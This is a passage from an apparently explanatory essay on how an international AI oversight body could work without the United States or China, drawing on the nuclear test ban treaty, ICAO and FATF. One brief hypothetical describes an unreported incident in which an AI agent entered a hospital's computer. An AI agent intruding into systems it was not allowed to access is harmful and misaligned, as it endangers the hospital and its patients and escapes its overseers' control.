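Inspectors would learn more sensitive information. War on the Rocks argues that almost every measure that gives one side more assurance also exposes more of the other's secrets, and that better AI makes this worse because analysts can infer more from the same data. For the unreported incident, inspectors could limit the exposure by asking only for records of outside connections, which would show that an agent had entered the hospital's computer but not how the developer had trained the agent.

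### Starting without the United States or China

A treaty can fail if it requires every important country to join before it takes effect. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. The United States and China signed but never ratified it, so it still isn't in force. Its organisation nevertheless built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The International Civil Aviation Organization, by contrast, opened in 1947 without the Soviet Union, which joined in 1970.

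An AI body could therefore begin once a fixed number of countries had ratified it, whichever countries they were. According to [Re]Group Playbook, more than 30 countries now support the September call to explore an international institution. Those countries would be enough to start, and they could agree on the standard, test one another's regulators and pool incident reports.

Which of the two large countries stayed out would make a difference:

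- Without China, the body would resemble Belfield's group of allies. It could still examine American regulators, but American officials could go on citing Chinese competition as a reason for restraint.
- Without the United States, the body would have no inspectors in California and little control over chips. It could restrict American services only by closing its members' markets.
- Without either country, it could oversee Mistral and Cohere, but few of the most capable models.

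It may be too early to choose a design. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared a ban on the spread of dangerous AI, a system of verification and an international monopoly. They concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible, but identified steps that would be useful under all three. Trager had proposed certification only a year earlier.

Countries can do some of the preparation without a treaty. The American think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together. Australia and Britain could test log inspections on a volunteer developer and measure how often the inspectors missed incidents the developer already knew about.

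A body that the United States hasn't joined could also assess it from outside. FATF's first blacklist consisted mostly of non-member countries. Auditors couldn't see the FTC's closed files, so they would have to rely on court records, embedded evaluators' reports and complaints from victims abroad.
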